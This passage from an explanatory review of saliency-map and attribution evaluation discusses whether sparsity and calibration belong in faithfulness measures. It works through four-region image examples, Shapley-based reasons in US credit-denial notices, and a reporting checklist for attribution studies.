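In a second comparison, on 51 photographs, the doctors preferred simple outlines around the most important areas to the clipped maps, again by about two to one. An outline doesn't show how much more one area matters than another, so these doctors were willing to do without proportions. But both comparisons measured only the doctors' preferences, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that diagnostic accuracy would have been a better test.

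### Testing proportions directly

None of these experiments measured Deletion Correlation or Insertion Correlation, and none asked people how much more one region of an image mattered than another. The user study in Sun's 2026 thesis examines evidence and written explanations in fact-checking, not attribution scores. Alqaraawi and colleagues do point out that people can't tell from a saliency map whether removing a highlighted feature would lower the class score a little or a lot, which is the problem that calibration might solve. They propose adding a measure of how sensitive the model is to that feature in general, because a map of one image may not apply to the next.

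The experiment that Gomez and colleagues outlined compares explanation methods, so it would not isolate the effect of calibration. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients differ in resolution, smoothness and the order of the regions, as well as in the sizes of their scores. The softmax demonstration in the same paper suggests a cleaner design. Researchers could mask each region of an image on its own, measure the effects, and use them as a calibrated map. They could then make flatter and sharper versions with the regions in the same order, and show each version to a different group.

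Each group would estimate how far masking one region lowers the class score, relative to masking another. If people read brightness as a proportion, the group with the calibrated map should give the most accurate estimates. Asking the same groups to name the most important region, and timing their answers, would test whether the sharper map is easier to read. Asking them to predict the model's output on a new image would show whether either advantage extends to that task.

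## Arguments over including sparsity and calibration in evaluation

No user study has yet isolated the effect of sparsity or calibration in a saliency map, so the case for measuring them rests largely on argument. Researchers disagree about whether the two properties are valuable in themselves and whether calibration is separate from faithfulness.

### Reporting both alongside faithfulness

Gomez and colleagues proposed reporting sparsity and calibration alongside the deletion and insertion areas. They concede that their sparsity formula ignores the class score, but they don't consider this a problem because they intended people to read sparsity together with measures that do use the model.

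Other researchers also treat simplicity as a separate category. Bhatt and colleagues list it with faithfulness and stability, and cite philosophers of science who favour minimal explanations containing only relevant features. According to Caicedo and colleagues, Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, has separate categories for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Nauta and colleagues surveyed 300 papers and identified twelve properties of explanations, which Subhash and colleagues reduced to four: robustness, faithfulness, compactness and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people). Calibration is not a separate category in this list of four.

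Subhash and colleagues argue that measuring properties separately is practical because researchers who know which properties a task requires can rule out unsuitable methods by computation before paying for a user study. With separate scores, researchers can also see when a method has become simpler by becoming less faithful.

The main objection is that sparsity and calibration are not independent. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the Gini index unchanged, so scores that are proportional to the effects have the same Gini index as the effects. Once the removal rule is fixed, a perfectly calibrated map can therefore have only one level of sparsity, which the model determines. In the four-region example, that level is a Gini index of 0.38, compared with 0.09 for the flattened map and 0.65 for the over-sharpened map. A map with an index above 0.38 cannot be perfectly calibrated,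 so the two properties cannot both be maximised.

Given this objection, a better use for sparsity may be to compare the map's Gini index with that of the measured effects. The map is too flat if its index is lower and too sharp if it is higher. But equal values don't prove calibration, since swapping the scores of regions A and D would leave the map's index at 0.38.

### Counting calibration as part of faithfulness

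People can read attribution scores as amounts, so an explanation with the wrong proportions is unfaithful even if the order is right. Bhatt and colleagues' definition of faithfulness already requires proportionality, and the embryo study by Gomez and colleagues lists DC and IC under "Faithfulness metrics".

One could object that this makes faithfulness too broad to be useful. The seven measures in the embryo study put five different approaches first, and Gomez and colleagues end by stressing how difficult faithfulness is to define. But removing DC and IC would not make the remaining measures agree. The deletion and insertion areas both use only the order of the regions, yet BR-NPA ranked first of nine on deletion and sixth on insertion, and RISE did the reverse.

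### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues offer an explanation for such conflicts. They argue that researchers share a general idea of faithfulness, which is that an explanation should be accurate about the model. But accuracy can be judged only against a definite claim, and a list of scores doesn't determine how people should read it. Each measure fills this gap with three choices:

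1. which altered inputs to compare with the original
2. which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, given what the explanation is taken to claim
3. how to combine the results, for example as a mean or a correlation

They rewrote eight existing measures in these terms, in such a way that each still ranks explanations exactly as before. The eight fall into three groups:

- **Correspondence:** the scores should predict or track changes in the output. This group contains infidelity and the correlation of Bhatt and colleagues.
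- **Dependence:** changing the features that the explanation identifies should change the output. Comprehensiveness is an example.
- **Retained support:** the selected features should be enough to keep the output high, or changing the others should make little difference. Sufficiency and the insertion area belong here.

Calibration is a form of correspondence. DC-NC, which masks one region at a time, is Bhatt and colleagues' correlation computed with one region per group. DC fits the framework less well, because it measures each drop in score between two altered images, while the framework compares every altered image with the original.

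Shanklin and colleagues require the second choice to depend on the model's output. A sparsity formula uses only the attribution map, so on their account sparsity cannot be part of faithfulness, though calibration can.

They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if the measures can prefer opposite explanations of the same output. The four-region example, with effects of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, provides a case:

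| Map | Scores for A, B, C, D | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D swapped | 0.50, 0.30, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.005 |
| Over-sharpened | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.043 |

The over-sharpened map scores better on deletion area because its attributions are in the right order, while the other map scores better on infidelity because the sizes of its attributions are closer to the effects.

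Such conflicts could in principle come from measurement error or from rival ideas of what faithfulness means. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that the measures they studied fill in the details of the same idea differently. The example supports their case against measurement error, since all the effects in it are known exactly and the two measures still disagree. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether some choices, such as the value that replaces a removed feature, are better seen as sources of error, so part of the conflict between measures on real images may still be error.

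Shanklin and colleagues argue that developers must justify their choice of measure by how the explanation is used. Developers can appeal to the explanation's form, the rules that govern it, or the purposes it serves. Shanklin and colleagues make this argument to respond to the concern that this account would let developers choose whichever measure makes their method look best.

### Credit-denial notices

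Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Congress introduced the requirement in 1976, partly to discourage discrimination and partly to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. A 2026 rule changed other parts of the same regulation but kept the notice requirement.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds of default between the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest contributions. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default.)

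Shanklin and colleagues compare only notices that list the same number of factors, *k*, which removes sparsity from the comparison. If each listed factor counts equally, a notice listing *k* of *m* factors has a Gini index of 1 − *k*/*m*, whichever factors it lists. The notices also don't give the factors' relative weights, because lenders don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The comparison therefore depends only on whether the right factors are listed.

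The right factors still depend on what the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose each missed payment adds 1 to the log-odds, and every ten percentage points of available credit used adds 0.5. An applicant has missed three payments and uses 80% of the available credit.

| Reference profile | Contribution of missed payments | Contribution of credit use |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment, 60% of credit used | 2 | 1 |
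| No missed payments, 10% of credit used | 3 | 3.5 |

The main reason is missed payments with the first profile and credit use with the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. The official guidance on the regulation includes a similar benchmark, the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allow such a profile, but their illustration uses a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

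The Shapley method's treatment of interactions is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, giving each 2. A notice limited to two reasons would therefore list delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either interacting factor alone would remove the full 4. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

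Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but could leave out factors that caused the penalty. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one does not remove the penalty, so neither would be listed. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking open, so their framework narrows the options but does not always select one.

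They also don't address how long a notice should be. Under the rules, lenders must include every factor that was a principal reason, so a shorter notice is not necessarily better.

### A correct explanation with the worst possible sparsity

Sparsity is not a merit in itself, because a sparse explanation can misrepresent the model. Suppose a model adds ten features, each equal to 1 with a baseline of 0, to give an output of 10. Removing any feature lowers the output by 1, whichever others are missing, so the only correct attribution gives every feature a score of 1. A sparser explanation that gives the first feature a score of 10 and the others 0 also satisfies completeness, but it wrongly attributes the whole output to the first feature.

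| Measure | Better if | Correct, ten scores of 1 | Wrong, one score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | higher | 0 | 0.90 |
| Entropy complexity | lower | 2.30 | 0 |
| Deletion AUC | lower | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DC | higher | undefined | undefined |
| Infidelity after rescaling, one feature removed at a time | lower | 0 | 0.90 |
| MAS insertion | higher | 0.50 | 0.05 |

When all the features have equal effects, the correct explanation gets the worst possible Gini index, and any error in its proportions would improve the index. The deletion area can't correct for this, because removing the features in any order gives the same curve. DC can't either, because correlation requires the effects to vary. Only measures that compare proportions without subtracting the mean can be used to identify the correct explanation. An evaluation that reported only sparsity, the two areas and DC would therefore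 rank the wrong explanation higher.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation with equal attributions would be complex "even if it is faithful". Caicedo and colleagues likewise say that sparseness describes an explanation's shape, not its correctness.

### Sparsity as a tie-breaker

Supporters of sparsity can reply that it should only be used to choose between equally faithful explanations. How well this works depends on how faithfulness is tested. If the test uses only the order of the scores, all the softmax versions of a map tie, and breaking the tie by sparsity selects the sharpest. As the softmax coefficient grows, this would push all the attribution onto region A. If the test requires the right proportions and the removal rule is fixed, all the explanations that pass have the same Gini index, so sparsity can't be used to choose between them.

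A tie-breaker is more useful when several different explanations are true. If the classifier can recognise a car by either headlight, someone who wants to know what was enough for the decision needs to be told about only one, while someone who wants to know everything the classifier could have used needs both. Shanklin and colleagues make a similar distinction for explanations that select features without scoring them. The selection can mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to support it.

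In the sum of ten features, eight features must stay even if a loss of 25% of the output is acceptable. Effective complexity would be eight for both explanations in the table, so it avoids the error of the Gini index, but it describes the model more than the explanation.

### Sparsity set by the reader's needs

Another reply is that different readers need explanations of different lengths. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant or a heart patient with a scientist studying how proteins interact. The applicant and the patient want a short list in which every item is worth acting on. The scientist may accept some false leads, and spend longer reading, to avoid missing a real one. The apartment-price experiments also suggest that eight exact numbers can overwhelm people.

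This is a good reason to limit the length of explanations for some readers, but not to give methods credit for high sparsity. A length limit applies equally to every method, so methods can be compared on how well they use the available space. A score that rises with sparsity rewards a method for shifting attribution onto fewer features even when the reader could take in more.

One way to shorten an explanation without changing the proportions of the scores is to calculate them all, show only the largest, and state how much of the total they represent. For the sum of ten features, one could show three scores and state that they account for 30% of the output, so the reader knows that most of the explanation is missing.

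Another option is to group the features. If all ten measure credit history, a single factor with a score of 10 is both short and correct. The bank's method uses groups partly because applicants can understand a factor such as credit history more easily than its components. Grouping doesn't solve the problem of dividing the joint effect of features that interact across groups, but it avoids arbitrarily favouring one feature over another in the same group.

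### When the sizes matter

Whether calibration is necessary depends on what someone wants to do with the scores.

| Use | What has to be right | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Name the top few reasons | which features are above the cut-off | comprehensiveness or sufficiency |
| Rank all the features | the order | deletion and insertion areas |
| Say that one feature mattered twice as much as another | proportions within one explanation | infidelity after rescaling |
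| Add up the scores of several features | proportions for groups as well as single features | infidelity after rescaling, with groups of different sizes |
| Compare scores between inputs | one scale for all the explanations | infidelity with the same multiplier for every input |
| Predict the change in output | equality of scores and effects | infidelity without rescaling |

The credit example shows how adding scores can give the wrong total. High credit use has a Shapley value of 2 and delinquency has 3, but correcting both would lower the log-odds by 7, not 5, because correcting credit use removes the whole interaction. The scores of the two interacting factors add up to 4, which is how much correcting both of those would lower the log-odds. A set of scores can thus be accurate for one group of features and misleading for another.

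Calibration as defined so far concerns only the proportions within one explanation, so it is not enough for comparing inputs. Suppose two factors add 3 and 2 to one applicant's log-odds, and 0.3 and 0.2 to another's. If software scales each explanation to sum to 1, both applicants get scores of 0.6 and 0.4. Each explanation is perfectly calibrated, but the factors had ten times the effect on the first applicant's log-odds. Averaging the scaled scores over many people would also hide such differences.

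Even a perfectly calibrated attribution score doesn't support every claim people make about it. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading a score as the change in the prediction when a feature increases by one unit. They also warn against treating a score as evidence about causes in the world, since it describes a model's output relative to a chosen baseline.

A list of top reasons requires only the order of the factors, but a tiny difference can decide that order. If the second and third factors have contributions of 2.01 and 1.99, a two-reason notice includes one and omits the other. Someone auditing the lender would need the sizes of the contributions to see how close they were, even though the applicant's notice doesn't contain them.

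### What a report of results should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use additive attributions. It asks researchers to specify the question, the method and the evidence. Several items directly affect the figures for sparsity or calibration:

| Item to report | How it affects sparsity or calibration |
|---|---|
| The model and the output explained | effects on a logit and on a probability can have different proportions |
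| What counts as a feature, and how the scores are processed for display | grouping, absolute values, normalisation and clipping can change both properties |
| The baseline | it determines the effect of removing a feature |
| What it means for a feature to be absent | replacing features independently, or in line with those still present, can give different effects |
| The approximation budget, random seeds and uncertainty | random error can make an even explanation look sparser |
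| At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | the choice determines whether anyone has tested the sizes |

The other items cover the path or sampling design, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, its known failure modes, and a sanity check that tests whether randomising the model's weights or training labels changes the explanation.

The checklist doesn't include sparsity, which is reasonable given the argument above. Its weakness is the item on faithfulness, which lets researchers choose between infidelity; comprehensiveness and sufficiency; retraining after removing features; and the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. Of these, only infidelity tests the sizes of the scores. Researchers could therefore comply with all ten items and publish heatmaps with a colour scale without checking whether the scores shown by the colours are in the right proportions.

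Three additions would close this gap:

- **The intended reading.** Researchers should state whether readers may use the scores to select features, rank them, compare their sizes or predict changes in the output, and choose a test that matches.
- **Separate results for order and size.** A combined score can hide bad scaling behind a good order. If the measure of size is a correlation, the report should also give the spread of the effects, since a low correlation means little when they are nearly equal.
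- **Sparsity as a description.** Any sparsity figure needs its formula, its treatment of negative scores and the number of features. Where possible, it should appear next to the same figure for the measured effects, so that readers can tell whether a sparse explanation reflects the model or exaggerates its focus.
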